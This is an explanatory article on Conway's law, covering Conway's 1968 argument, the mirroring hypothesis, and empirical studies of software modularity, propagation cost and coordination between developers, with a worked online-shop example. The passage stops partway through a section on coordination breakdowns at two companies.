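# Conway's law and who understands a system built by many teams

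## What Conway argued in 1968

Conway's law is the claim that organizations produce designs whose structure copies their own communication structure. It is named after Melvin Conway, a computer programmer who published the idea in the trade magazine *Datamation* in April 1968. Conway (1968) meant it to apply to anything a group designs, though people mostly quote it about software. His examples in *How Do Committees Invent?* include a public transport network, a weapon system, the investigation of an air crash and the United States government.

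Fred Brooks cited the article in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects, and called the idea "Conway's Law". The editors of the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the article in 1967 on the grounds that Conway had not proved his thesis. Conway has since remarked that the rejection had more to do with differing notions of proof than with his article. But the editors had a point, because although one part of the argument comes close to a proof, the part people usually quote is a generalization from experience.

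### Parts, interfaces and teams

For example, three teams might build the software for a small online shop. One team builds the catalogue, which displays products and prices. Another builds the checkout, which takes orders and payments. The third builds the delivery part, which sends packing instructions to the warehouse. The checkout uses prices from the catalogue, and the delivery part uses orders from the checkout, but the catalogue and the delivery part don't exchange any data.

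Each of these needs is a technical dependency, meaning that a change in one part may require a change in another. If the catalogue team switches from storing prices in euros to storing them in cents, the checkout team must change its code, or the shop will charge customers a hundred times too much. The agreed way for two parts to exchange data or requests is their interface. It includes unwritten conventions, such as whether a price already contains sales tax.

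The teams could build the shop as a monolith, meaning software built and released as one program, or as a service architecture. A service architecture consists of many separately run programs that call one another over a network, each usually assigned to one team. Programmers call the small ones microservices. As James Lewis and Martin Fowler explain in *Microservices* (2014), changing a small piece of a monolith requires rebuilding and releasing all of it, whereas with services the checkout team can often release a new checkout by itself. Changing an interface still takes coordination with whoever uses it. The dependencies remain either way, since the checkout needs prices.

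### From the division of work to the map

Conway argued that before any design exists, somebody has to form a provisional idea of the system's parts, because the work can't be divided without one. Managers then set up groups and delegate a part to each. The groups coordinate and finally consolidate their subdesigns into a single design.

Conway argued that delegating work already limits the choice of design. If a design needs two groups to work closely together and no communication channel connects them, nobody can pursue it effectively. He therefore wrote that there is "no such thing as a design group which is both organized and unbiased". Every further delegation narrows the choice again. A project could in principle stop and reorganize around a better idea, but Conway thought people were reluctant to do so because abandoning their own work is painful and expensive and makes the designers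 look uncertain.

He then draws two graphs, each a set of points joined by lines. In the graph of the system, each point is a part and each line an interface. In the graph of the organization, each point is a design group and each line a channel of communication. Every part *x* was designed by some group *X*, so every point in the first graph has a counterpart in the second. If a line joins parts *x* and *y*, groups *X* and *Y* must have negotiated that interface, so a line must also join *X* and *Y*. In the shop, the line from catalogue to checkout corresponds to the meetings where the two teams agreed on the format of a price.

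A map that always sends connected points to connected points is a homomorphism. A map *f* from the parts of a system to the groups of an organization is therefore a homomorphism if (*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) is a line of the organization whenever (*x*, *y*) is a line of the system.

Conway also asserts the converse. If no line runs between *x* and *y*, their designers had nothing to negotiate, so no line runs between *X* and *Y*. He concludes from both claims that the graphs are identical wherever each part has its own group. Where one group designed several parts, the organization's graph looks like the system's graph with those parts merged into one.

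The converse, that teams which communicate build parts that connect, is much weaker. The catalogue and delivery teams may share an office and talk all day although their parts exchange nothing. The converse holds only if "communication" means negotiation about an interface, and then it is true by definition. Conway saw part of this difficulty and conceded in a footnote that his claim might be trivial, depending on what one means by meaningful negotiation. He wrote that it might instead rest on an observation about people, that one group almost never compromises its design for another unless it absolutely has to.

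### The weak claim and the strong claim

Two claims are called Conway's law. The weak one is that two groups that never communicate cannot build a working interface. The strong one is that the finished design is a copy of the organization. Conway's article argues the strong claim, and in a note written 42 years later he put it even more strongly, saying that any organization that designs a system will "inevitably" produce such a copy.

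The homomorphism does not show that a design copies the structure of the organization that produced it. Suppose a single team builds the whole shop. Every part then maps to that team, and every interface falls inside it. The map exists whether the shop has three tidy parts, thirty, or a tangle that nobody could draw, so a one-team organization can produce a design of any shape.

Matsutani, Ohmori and colleagues (2023) work through this case in *Conway's law, revised from a mathematical viewpoint*. Under the usual textbook definition, no point has a line to itself, so one team could not own two connected parts. They therefore loosen the definition so that two connected parts must go either to connected teams or to the same team. They think Conway's model excluded communication inside a group, but his description of the groups *X* and *Y* as "not necessarily distinct" suggests otherwise. Under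 the looser definition, a single gifted person could build a system of any complexity, and the researchers mention the birth of the Linux operating system as a possible example. Any design also fits if there are enough teams and every team talks to every other.

So the map rules out designs only where some teams do not talk. If the catalogue and delivery teams have no contact and the shop's director wants delivery dates on the product pages, the design needs an interface between the two parts, but the organization has no matching line of communication. Matsutani and colleagues expect the result to be a reduced system that does fit the organization, though they do not recommend this outcome. The pages would either omit the dates or get them through the checkout, whose team talks to both of the others. The director could also make the original design possible by introducing the two teams to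 each other or giving both parts to one team.

Because of that last option, the strong claim needs more than the map. Conway added two premises. The first is that many designs could do any given job, so something has to select among them. The second is that organizations do not freely rearrange who talks to whom, and that large ones are the least flexible. If both hold, designers will tend to choose a design that suits the channels they already have. Colyer, in *How Do Committees Invent? and Ironies of Automation*, argues that readers neglect Conway's point that an organization's structure limits which designs its members can contemplate. Both premises are claims about how people behave, and they could be true of some companies but not others.

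Conway backed his claims with anecdotes. A contract research organization had eight people to write two compilers, which are programs that translate a programming language into instructions for a machine. Managers assigned five people to the compiler for the language COBOL, which ran in five phases, and three to the one for ALGOL, which ran in three. In another story, two military services were ordered to develop a common weapon system and, after great effort, "produced a copy of their organization chart". Later writers retold the compiler story. O'Reilly's *Conway's Law and System Design* repeats Eric Raymond's version, from a dictionary of programmers' slang, in which four groups working on a compiler will produce a four-pass compiler. The stories are weak evidence, because Conway picked them to fit his argument and gave no count of projects where the numbers failed to match.

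Lewis and Fowler give a more recent example that at least shows how team structure can shape software. Companies often divide their programmers by layer, with one team for the screens that users see, one for the server and one for the database. Even a simple change then becomes a cross-team project that needs approval for time and budget. Programmers avoid this by putting new logic into whichever layer they have access to, and after some years the logic is scattered across all the layers. *Microservices* instead proposes dividing both the software and the teams by business function, much as the shop does. This account, too, is based on practitioners' experience, without measurements.

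The weak claim seems safer, but how safe depends on what "communicate" means. The claim is false if only conversation counts, because programmers routinely use interfaces whose designers they have never met, by reading the documentation. If reading counts too, the claim is nearly the truism that Conway worried about in his footnote. *The Specification Gap* (2026), an experiment with AI programs that write code, takes the broad view by treating the programs' shared specification as their communication. The claim also concerns only interfaces that work. Colfer and Baldwin point out in *The mirroring hypothesis* (2016) that two parts can have a latent dependency that their designers never discussed, and that it may come to light when the system breaks down.

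### Why large systems disintegrate

Conway thought that the structures of large systems tend to fall apart during development, far more than those of small ones. He was thinking of the big military information systems of the previous dozen years, and he explained in three steps why this happened to them.

Conway argued that the trouble begins when too many people work on a design. When a system becomes almost too complex for its first designer to understand, the designer can either struggle to simplify it or delegate. Conway thought that managers' incentives make delegation almost inevitable. A manager who misses a deadline without having used every available resource looks guilty of mismanagement, and one whose prestige depends on the size of a budget has a reason to hire. Fear of blame also affects the choice of contractors. If a small, inventive firm fails, the manager who chose it is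 blamed, whereas an established firm's failure is taken as evidence that the problem was hard.

Next, communication breaks down because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of people. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which Conway rounded to half the square of *n*. The eight compiler writers make 28 pairs, and a hundred people make 4,950. Nobody could keep so many channels open and still get any work done, so organizations restrict them. In what Conway called a military-style organization, each person has one superior and at most about seven subordinates. A chief with seven subordinates, each of whom has seven more, heads an organization of 57 people. They form 1,596 possible pairs but have only 56 reporting lines, so if everyone keeps to the chart, 1,540 pairs have no direct channel. When two people in such a pair work on parts that depend on each other,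 they have to settle questions through their managers, or the questions go unsettled.

The last step is the homomorphism. The gaps in the organization reappear as gaps in the design.

Conway concluded that two people working for a year and a hundred people working for a week are not equal resources, even though an accountant would price them about the same. The two groups cannot organize themselves in the same way, so they will not design the same system. He expected the two people to design the better one, "if they are well chosen and survive the experience", and again cited only experience as evidence. He advised managers to organize a design effort according to the need for communication, and to keep the organization lean and flexible, because the first design is almost never the best one and the need for communication changes with the design.

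### Thompson's reverse direction and the two matrices

A year before Conway's article appeared, James Thompson, a professor of business administration and sociology at Indiana University, had argued for a similar correspondence, but with technical dependencies shaping the organization rather than the reverse. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) collects the numbered propositions that make up much of his book, *Organizations in Action*. Thompson held that rational organizations group positions to minimize coordination costs. They first put positions that depend on each other in both directions into local, partly self-governing groups. They then group positions where one person's output is the next person's input. If mutual dependence still crosses the boundaries between groups, the organization links those groups into a larger one. On this account, if the shop's catalogue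 and checkout teams find they need each other every day, their managers will merge them or move them to the same floor. Colfer and Baldwin found no evidence that Thompson and Conway knew of each other.

Conway's account is compatible with Thompson's. In it, groups are formed from a provisional idea of the system, and the advice to organize according to the need for communication amounts to Thompson's proposition put as a recommendation. The compiler example also fits both accounts. Conway mentions in passing that the managers estimated the difficulty of each job before assigning five people to the COBOL compiler and three to the other. COBOL may have ended up with five phases because five people worked on it, or it may have been given five people because it was the bigger job, which would have needed more phases anyway.

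Colfer and Baldwin call the testable form of Conway's law the mirroring hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, organizational ties between people correspond to dependencies between the parts they work on, and either can cause the other. An organizational tie is a link that helps people coordinate, such as regular communication, a shared site or a shared employer. To test the hypothesis, researchers fill in two matrices. Colfer and Baldwin give an example with three tasks, in which Task 2 depends on Task 1. The first matrix records this dependency with an x in the row for Task 2 and the column for Task 1.

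| Technical dependencies | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | * | | |
| Task 2 | x | * | |
| Task 3 | | | * |

The second matrix has the people on its diagonal. Alice (A) is responsible for Task 1, Bob (B) for Task 2 and Carol (C) for Task 3. In the shop, Alice might write the catalogue, Bob the checkout that reads prices from it, and Carol a job vacancies page that uses neither. An entry off the diagonal marks a tie between two people.

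| Organizational ties | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A | | |
| Task 2 | ab | B | |
| Task 3 | | | C |

The prediction is that both matrices have entries in the same cells, as they do here. An x without a matching tie would be a dependency that nobody coordinates, while a tie without an x, say between Alice and Carol, would be contact that the work does not require. That organizations that match their systems do better work is a separate hypothesis, and testing it also requires data on performance.

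The method has two weaknesses. First, conversations leave few traces, so researchers often record whether people share a site or an employer instead, though two people can work for the same firm for years without speaking. Second, a perfect match between the matrices fits Conway's explanation and Thompson's equally well. To distinguish them, researchers have to know whether the organization or the system changed first, or change one and observe the other. Colfer and Baldwin's review left out experiments, so most of the 142 studies it covered did neither in a controlled way.

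### Shape, knowledge and ownership

The matrices describe the shape of a system and of the organization behind it, but not whether anyone understands the system as a whole or answers for what it does. Later research has measured these things too, and they are easy to confuse, so the terms need definitions. Knowledge of the whole is the ability to predict and explain how the parts behave together, as distinct from knowledge of each part. An owner is a person or team with both the duty and the authority to answer for a part, an interface or a behavior of the whole system.

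Suppose that the shop's last lamp left the warehouse an hour ago. The catalogue still displays the lamp because it receives no stock figures. The checkout accepts payment for anything in the catalogue, and the delivery part sets aside orders that the warehouse cannot fill. Every part works as its team designed it, but a customer has paid for a lamp that will not come. Conway's law offers an explanation, which is that the catalogue and delivery parts have no interface because their teams never talked. The person who best understands the behavior may be a clerk who answers complaints and has no authority over the software. The director has that authority but may not know why the problem keeps happening.

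Conway's law directly concerns only the shape of a system, so it does not establish that nobody knows the whole when many teams each learn their own part. Some theory does support that conclusion. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas recommended that each part of a program hide its design decisions from the others, so that people could work on one part without knowing the rest. If they follow that advice, knowledge should divide along the same lines as the work. But Colfer and Baldwin warn that it need not, because firms that assemble complex products from suppliers' parts often know more than they make. A monolith does not guarantee understanding either, since Lewis and Fowler have found that a large one can span too many areas of the business for a team's members to hold in their heads. And if Conway was right that designers delegate when a system nears the limits of their comprehension,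 a large system may exceed any one person's understanding however managers divide it. These arguments cannot settle the matter without evidence about what engineers know.

Ownership also needs its own evidence. Lewis and Fowler commend Amazon's rule of "you build, you run it", under which a team looks after its software for as long as it is in use and is called when it fails at night. The rule gives every service an owner, but it makes no one responsible for the unsent lamp, which is the joint result of three services. The same gap could open in the AI services model, Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI take the form of many bounded, task-specific services rather than one general agent. In the shop, the director could close the gap without changing any dependency in the software, by making one person responsible for every order from purchase to delivery, with the power to overrule all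 three teams.

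## Comparisons of products built by different kinds of organization

If the strong form of Conway's law is right, two organizations with different lines of communication should produce differently structured designs even when they build the same thing. The designs should look alike if the task itself determines which parts depend on each other. Researchers can test this with software, because several common kinds of program exist in two versions, one from a company and one from a scattered community of volunteers.

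In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) compared open-source programs with programs built by companies and small dedicated teams. Anyone may read, copy and change open-source code. Its contributors are mostly volunteers with different employers, locations and goals, and nobody has formal authority over them. Members of the companies and dedicated teams typically share a site, an employer and a boss. The researchers predicted that the open-source communities would write more modular programs, meaning that a larger share of the dependencies would lie within parts rather than between them.

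### Choosing the pairs

Many open-source projects are the work of one or two people, so they cannot represent a large, loose community. MacCormack and colleagues therefore considered only widely used projects with at least 300 files of code, and few qualified. They matched each project that did with a program of the same type and, as far as possible, a similar size.

The commercial half of each pair was harder to find because companies keep their code private. Only one of the six programs, a personal finance program called MyBooks, was an ordinary commercial product. For four others, the researchers substituted programs that a company had written and later released to the public, and treated the first public release as a record of the company's design. These were the word processor StarWriter, the spreadsheet StarCalc, Sun's operating system Solaris, and XNU, the core of Apple's Mac OS X.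 The sixth, the database Berkeley DB, had an open-source license but was written by a handful of developers working closely together.

The open-source programs mostly came from much larger and more dispersed groups. GnuCash, the counterpart of MyBooks, lists 138 contributors in 27 countries, and their e-mail addresses point to 76 organizations. The two versions of the Linux operating system in the sample list 228 and 515 contributors, but the spreadsheet Gnumeric lists only 19.

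### Propagation cost

MacCormack and colleagues used the source file as their unit of analysis because programmers usually take responsibility for whole files. One file depends on another if it calls a function there, which means it uses the other file's code to carry out a task. In the shop, a checkout file that calls the catalogue's price function depends on the catalogue file, but the catalogue file depends on the checkout file only if it also calls a function there. The researchers used a commercial tool to extract these calls from each program's code.

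Counting only direct calls understates how far a change can spread. If file A calls file C and C calls file E, a change to E may force changes to C and then to A. The researchers therefore calculated each program's propagation cost, which is the average share of a system's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of dependencies.

They illustrate the calculation with six elements. A calls B and C, B calls D, C calls E, and E calls F. The table below gives the number of calls that lead from the element in each row to the element in each column. It includes zeros because the researchers count every element as depending on itself.

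| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | | 0 | | 1 | | |
| C | | | 0 | | 1 | 2 |
| D | | | | 0 | | |
| E | | | | | 0 | 1 |
| F | | | | | | 0 |

Fifteen of the 36 cells contain a number, so the propagation cost is 15/36, or about 42%. The last column shows that a change to F could affect A, C and E as well as F itself. A change to A could affect only A.

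For a real program, a computer finds the filled cells by matrix multiplication. Let *M* be the matrix of direct calls, with a 1 for each call and a 0 everywhere else. Then *M*² has a non-zero entry wherever a chain of two calls exists, *M*³ wherever a chain of three exists, and so on. The filled cells are the non-zero entries in the sum of these powers, starting with *M*⁰ for each element's dependence on itself.

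Propagation cost depends on the arrangement of the calls as well as their number. If F also called A, then A, C, E and F would form a loop, and each would depend on all six elements. This one extra call would raise the number of filled cells from 15 to 27 and the propagation cost from 42% to 75%.

### Results for every pair

| Type of program | Open-source program | Propagation cost | Company or small-team program | Propagation cost | Ratio |
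|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.74% | MyBooks | 47.14% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.25% | StarWriter | 41.77% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.62% | StarCalc | 54.31% | 2.3 |
| Operating system | Linux | 7.18% | Solaris | 22.59% | 3.1 |
| Operating system | Linux (smaller version) | 7.21% | XNU | 24.83% | 3.4 |
| Database | MySQL | 11.30% | Berkeley DB | 43.23% | 3.8 |

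The open-source program has the lower propagation cost in every pair. According to the study's abstract, the costs differ by up to a factor of eight, but the largest ratio within a pair is about six. The ratio is near eight only between the highest value in the table, for the spreadsheet StarCalc, and the lowest, for the operating system Linux, and these programs do different jobs.

These differences are still large. The researchers estimate that a change to an average file in Solaris could affect more than 2,400 others. The differences don't arise simply because companies write more calls between files. Gnumeric has slightly denser direct calls than StarCalc but less than half its propagation cost. MyBooks has one large central block of interdependent files, whereas GnuCash has many small groups of files with few calls between them, apart from one shared group that much of the program uses.

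A designer could easily miss how much the files in Berkeley DB depend on each other. They sit in many small folders, which makes the program look more modular than MySQL, yet a change to one file could affect 43% of the program. MacCormack and colleagues remark that the commercial managers they work with almost always think their designs are highly modular. But the diagrams on the managers' whiteboards rarely match the calls in the code, partly because indirect dependencies are hard to observe.

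### How much five pairs can prove

The researchers found a statistically significant difference within each pair. But their tests treat a program's files as the sample, so they show only that those two particular programs differ. For a conclusion about the two kinds of organization, the sample is the five pairs, one for each type of program. If each program in a pair were equally likely to be the more modular, the probability that the open-source one would be more modular in all five pairs is 1/32, or about 3%.

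That calculation assumes the pairs are independent, but they are not fully independent because StarWriter and StarCalc belong to the same office suite from the same German company. Counting them as one observation leaves four pairs and a probability of 1/16, or about 6%, which is above the conventional 5% threshold.

Some of the pairs are also loosely matched. MacCormack and colleagues did not test whether the programs in a pair did the same things. Berkeley DB, for example, is an embedded database, which programmers build into another program, while MySQL is a relational database. The largest ratio comes from comparing a version of MyBooks written in the early 1990s with GnuCash, whose first full version appeared in 1998, so GnuCash's developers may have benefited from what the industry had learned in between. Linux and Solaris are better matched in this respect, since both date from 1991–92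 and draw on the older system Unix. Solaris has nearly twice as many files as Linux, but the researchers had found that propagation cost tends to stay level or fall as a program grows, so the larger size of Solaris should, if anything, have lowered its propagation cost.

Gnumeric's propagation cost is at least twice that of any other open-source program in the table. The researchers found from its change log that one person had made almost 40% of the changes and four people about 70%. In Apache, an open-source web server, the top four had made less than 25%, and the propagation cost was below 1% in the version closest to Gnumeric's size. The researchers concluded that Gnumeric, although it was open source, had a small, tight team, as the mirroring hypothesis would predict.

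This explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for it after seeing the result, and it weakens the rest of the comparison. If a tight team wrote Gnumeric, then Gnumeric and StarCalc came from the same kind of organization. Yet they still differ by a factor of 2.3, so something other than the contrast between companies and communities can produce a gap of that size.

### Modular code may attract volunteers

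Comparing better pairs of products would not show whether the organization or the design came first. MacCormack and colleagues describe two ways the organization could have shaped the code. First, programmers who share an office can solve a problem by using what they know about a colleague's part, which adds a dependency, while volunteers who never meet add fewer dependencies. Second, the designers may have chosen the structure deliberately. A company competing on speed and features may see little value in modularity, whereas the founder of an open-source project needs code that a newcomer can change without understanding all of it.

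The design of the code could also have shaped the organization. Volunteers can choose among many young projects, and they may join those whose code is already modular because it is easier to work on. Projects with tightly connected code would then fail to grow, whatever their founders intended. The sample cannot rule this out, because a project that put off volunteers would probably never have reached 300 files. Gnumeric's history fits this explanation. Its number of yearly contributors fell from a peak of more than 50 to between 10 and 15, and the researchers suggest that its tightly connected design may have been a major reason.

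The web browser Mozilla provides some evidence about the direction of causation because researchers could observe its design changing. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006) compared Linux with the first version of Mozilla, which came out of proprietary development, and then followed Mozilla through a deliberate redesign. According to Colfer and Baldwin, open-source developers had rejected the original code as too complex, so a tight-knit team at the software company Netscape rebuilt it for that loosely organized community, with the same functions but greater modularity.

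This case is hard to reconcile with Conway's word "inevitably". Colfer and Baldwin found three similar cases, among them Black & Decker's power tools and Sony's Walkman, in which a company team built a modular product that did not match its own organization. All four teams had made modularity a top priority and had to work against their organizations' habits. Colfer and Baldwin add that inside firms, supposedly separate modules very commonly become one large interconnected system. On this evidence, Conway described a real tendency, but managers can overcome it if they notice it and are willing to make the effort.

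Even if organization is the cause, comparing the pairs does not show which feature of it matters, because companies and communities differ in location, employment, authority and goals. The study did not test the effect of location alone, so it does not show that moving a team into separate buildings would make its code more modular.

### Networks of programmers

A more direct approach is to record who works with whom. In *A Quantitative Study on Conway's Law in Technical Architectures*, Grewe (2025) built a network connecting programmers who had recently changed the same code. Regression models showed what Grewe calls a strong link between the network's characteristics and the software's modularity. The study treats low complexity and small units of code as signs of a good, modular architecture. It also found that too much concentration of expertise went with lower quality, which resembles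 the case of Gnumeric.

The weakness of this method is that it derives both the network and the design from the code. If the catalogue and the checkout are in separate files, their programmers will seldom change the same code, so the network will split into two clusters however much the programmers talk. Modular code would tend to produce a modular network on this definition even if organizations had no influence on design. A strong correlation is therefore weaker evidence for Conway's law than it would be if Grewe had measured conversations or reporting lines.

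Li and Janes (2026), in *Organizational Cohesion in Microservice Architectures*, examined the assumption, often made alongside Conway's law, that each service in a microservice architecture has its own focused team. Their main case was Spinnaker, an open-source system of 12 services for releasing software. They analyzed 16,911 commits (recorded changes) by 712 developers between 2017 and 2025, then repeated the analysis on six other open-source systems.

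Li and Janes computed two scores for each service. The cohesion score is high when the people who change a service concentrate on it. For each pair of contributors, they multiplied the shares of each person's commits that went to the service, took the square root, and weighted the result by the pair's average share of all the service's commits. The cohesion score is the average over all pairs. If a checkout service has two contributors who make equal numbers of commits to it and work on nothing else, it scores 0.5. If one of them instead makes three quarters of her commits to other services, the score drops to 0.25. The coupling score measures how much the same people switch back and forth between a service and the others.

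In Spinnaker, the correlation between how focused a service's team was (cohesion) and how many people the service shared with other services (coupling) was only about 0.10. The correlation was also weak in the other systems, so a service can evidently have a focused core team and still share many people with other services. When Spinnaker's maintainers moved all the services into a single code repository, cohesion fell sharply and coupling rose sharply. Some of that change may be an artifact, since one commit in a shared repository can touch several services.

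Li and Janes caution that commits do not fully capture communication. They also did not compare the overlap between teams with the technical dependencies between services, so their result does not test Conway's law. But it does suggest that a chart assigning one team to each service may not accurately show who changes each service.

### A review of 142 studies

The comparisons so far concern software, but Colfer and Baldwin gathered evidence from many industries, including cars, aircraft, semiconductors and construction. In 2009 they searched 19 journals and an index of computing literature for terms such as "modularity" combined with "division of labor". They screened the results, followed up references and added works they already knew, which gave them 130 studies to read in full. They dropped 27 of these because the data could not connect technical dependencies with organizational ties.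 A second search in 2015 added 39, for a total of 142. They excluded simulations and experiments.

They classified 68 of the studies as descriptive, meaning that the studies examined whether ties and dependencies coincide. The table shows how many fully supported, partly supported or did not support the mirroring hypothesis.

| Subject of the study | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
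| Whole industries | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Work within a firm | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **All industries and firms** | **35 (70%)** | **11 (22%)** | **4 (8%)** |
| **Open collaborative projects** | **5 (28%)** | **3 (17%)** | **10 (56%)** |

Mirroring is common among firms, though three of the four studies that found no mirroring in firms were about software. Most studies of open collaborative projects found no mirroring, and most of those projects also produced software.

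This need not contradict the matched pairs, in which open-source projects behaved as the hypothesis predicted. The pairs show how modular the code is, whereas the review is about whether ties and dependencies fall in the same cells of the two matrices. Two networks can be equally modular and still correspond poorly, as Liu (2015) points out in *Products and Organizations, Mirrors in a Funhouse*. Suppose the shop's code divides cleanly into catalogue and checkout, and its programmers into an office in Oslo and an office in Lima, but each office has people working on both parts. The code and the organization are both modular, but the division between the offices does not correspond to the division in the code.

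Something similar happens in open-source projects. Five of the ten unsupportive studies described temporary groups that worked closely together in short bursts, and four described core developers who contributed to many modules. Colfer and Baldwin judged the tenth to be flawed. In FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, developers in different parts of the world worked on the same module on the same day. Contributors can often do without conversation because they can see what others have done by inspecting the code. They make a change, see what happens and undo it if it causes damage.

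Four of the five supportive studies found only that open-source code is modular and relatively easy to understand, which is the same kind of evidence as the matched pairs. If those four are excluded, only one of the remaining 14 studies clearly supports the claim that ties match dependencies in open projects.

### What came first in whole industries

The industry studies are more informative about cause than most of the others because they follow changes over time. In all seven descriptive studies, a more modular technical design appeared first, and the industry then broke up into more specialized firms. In computing, for example, the first modular computer system, System/360, opened the way for companies that made only particular parts. This order of events supports Thompson's view that technical dependencies shape organization. The bicycle industry moved toward integration instead. Shimano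 introduced a superior drivetrain, the set of parts that carries power from the pedals to the rear wheel, whose parts worked as a single system. Demand for separate parts disappeared, and specialist firms left the business.

Seven industries are a small sample, and Colfer and Baldwin counted studies without weighing their size or the strength of their results. They acknowledge that their categories were subjective and coarse. In a separate review, Liu found that researchers defined both modularity and mirroring inconsistently, so in many disputes they were arguing about different things. Liu also found less support for mirroring at higher levels of analysis, whereas Colfer and Baldwin found unanimous support at the level of whole industries. Because the percentages depend so much on the reviewer's categories, they should not be read as the odds that a given company mirrors its product.

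The remaining 74 studies examined whether mirroring helps performance, and support for this is weaker. Of the 64 that concerned firms, 21 found mirrored organizations doing well and 10 found unmirrored ones doing badly, so at most 31, just under half, favored the hypothesis. Thirteen found unmirrored organizations doing well, and six found mirrored ones doing badly. Twenty described successful firms that mirrored only partly, often because they deliberately kept knowledge of components they did not make. The counts total more than 64 because some studies fall into more than one group. No study reported a failure of partial mirroring, but researchers tend to study successful firms, so failures may have gone unrecorded.

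### When mirroring holds

Some researchers have looked for the conditions under which mirroring occurs, rather than asking whether it is true in general. In *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis*, Cabigiosu and Camuffo (2012) used data on 100 components to study three air-conditioning firms and their suppliers. Where the design around a component was stable, the firms shared less information with suppliers of loosely connected components than with suppliers of tightly connected ones. The mirroring hypothesis predicts this, since buyers and suppliers have less to discuss when the interface is settled.

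The same data contained no evidence that modularity alone makes a supply relationship work well. Performance depended on how much information the two sides shared, although sharing mattered less for more modular components. Cabigiosu and Camuffo also argue that the pattern for single components may not hold for a whole firm. Depending on its strategy and capabilities, a firm with more modular products may talk to its suppliers less, or more because modularity makes joint design work more beneficial.

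In *When the mirror gets misted up*, Furlan, Cabigiosu and Camuffo (2014) found that mirroring disappeared in the same industry for components whose technology was changing. Buyers and suppliers kept exchanging information even when these components were highly modular, probably because an interface covers only the dependencies its designers know about, and new technology creates others. Colfer and Baldwin attribute ten failures in their review to firms that divided the work before they understood such dependencies.

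Sorkun and Furlan (2017) later added to the list of conditions, identifying six factors in a review of studies critical of mirroring. Besides changing component technology, these include a novel or complex product design, capabilities spread across many suppliers, rivalry among leading firms and suppliers, and logistics costs. With so many exceptions, the hypothesis may become hard to refute unless researchers specify in advance which ones apply.

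*Breaking Mirror for the Customers* (Leo, 2022) studied 173 firms that build computer systems around Intel's x86 standard. Because the standard is modular and ready-made parts are widely available, the mirroring hypothesis predicts that these firms will buy their parts on the open market. Leo expected firms to do more of the work in-house when their customers needed high performance or could not tolerate a breakdown, and the data supported both predictions. Getting the most out of a computer requires knowing how its parts work inside, and many faults come from interactions that nobody notices until the parts are assembled. All the firms used the same basic architecture, so architecture alone cannot explain why some kept more of the work in-house than others.

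## Project records on coordination, delay and defects

Comparing finished products can show that a design resembles the organization behind it, but not what happens when two people change parts that depend on each other and never speak. Some researchers have studied this using records that software companies keep for their own use. A version control system stores every change to the code, with the date and the programmer's name. A tracker has an entry for each piece of work, such as a defect to fix or a feature to add, with the comments people wrote while doing it. Staff records give each programmer's team, manager and site. If programmers note the number of the tracker entry with each change, a script can join these records. Researchers can then work out, for thousands of pieces of work, who needed to coordinate, who did, how long the work took and whether the code later failed.

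### Calculating who needs to coordinate

The usual method goes back to *Identification of coordination requirements* (Cataldo, Wagstrom and colleagues, 2006) and starts from two matrices. The assignment matrix, *TA*, records which programmer changed which file. The dependency matrix, *TD*, records how often each pair of files changed together in earlier pieces of work, and its diagonal records how often each file changed.

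Suppose that in the online shop, Alice has changed the price file and Bob has changed the payment file. Carol, who now works on deliveries, has changed the packing file and fixed a fault in the payment file.

| *TA* | Prices | Payments | Packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 1 | 1 |

| *TD* | Prices | Payments | Packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 5 | 3 | 0 |
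| Payments | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Packing | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The coordination requirements are the product

*CR* = *TA* × *TD* × *TA*ᵀ

where *TA*ᵀ is the assignment matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The first multiplication shows how strongly each programmer's work bears on each file. For Alice the result is 5, 3 and 0. The second replaces the files with the people who changed them. Carol changed payments and packing, so the entry for Alice and Carol is 3 + 0 = 3.

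| *CR* | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Bob | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Carol | 3 | 8 | 14 |

All three pairs need to coordinate. Carol's repair to the payment file connects her and Alice, who would probably not have guessed that they needed to coordinate, since prices and packing have never changed together.

A third matrix, *CA*, records who actually coordinated. Socio-technical congruence is the share of pairs with an entry in *CR* that also have one in *CA*. If Alice and Bob talk, and so do Bob and Carol, but Alice and Carol don't, congruence is 2/3.

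This measure is crude in some respects. The 8 for Bob and Carol counts no more than the 3 for Alice and Carol, and a company in which everybody talked to everybody would score a perfect 1 no matter how much working time the talking took up. Researchers also have to decide what counts as coordination. *Improving Software Engineering Team Communication Through Stronger Social Networks* (2025), which applies the method to student teams, counts a message that one student posts in a thread started by another on the chat service Slack.

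### Delay and defects at two companies

The most detailed results are in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013). The study covered a young company that made a data storage product and an established one that made software for cars.

| | Storage project | Car project |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 39 months | 65 months |
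| Developers | 114, in 8 teams | 380, in 37 teams |
| Sites | 3, in North America | 8, in Europe and India |
| Code | about 5 million lines | about 7 million lines |
| Completed change requests | 8,257 | 4,170 |

For both projects, the researchers calculated congruence in two ways, counting either members of the same team or people at the same site as coordinating. The storage project also had records of conversation, so there the researchers counted two developers as coordinating if both had commented on a change request in the tracker, or if the two had discussed it in the company's chat channels. Three readers who did not know the research questions went through the chat logs to find those discussions.

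The researchers counted a failure when someone had later changed a file to fix a defect found after release. Such defects were rare in the car project because one could force a recall, so for that project the researchers used defects found during integration and system testing, which included trials in a real car.

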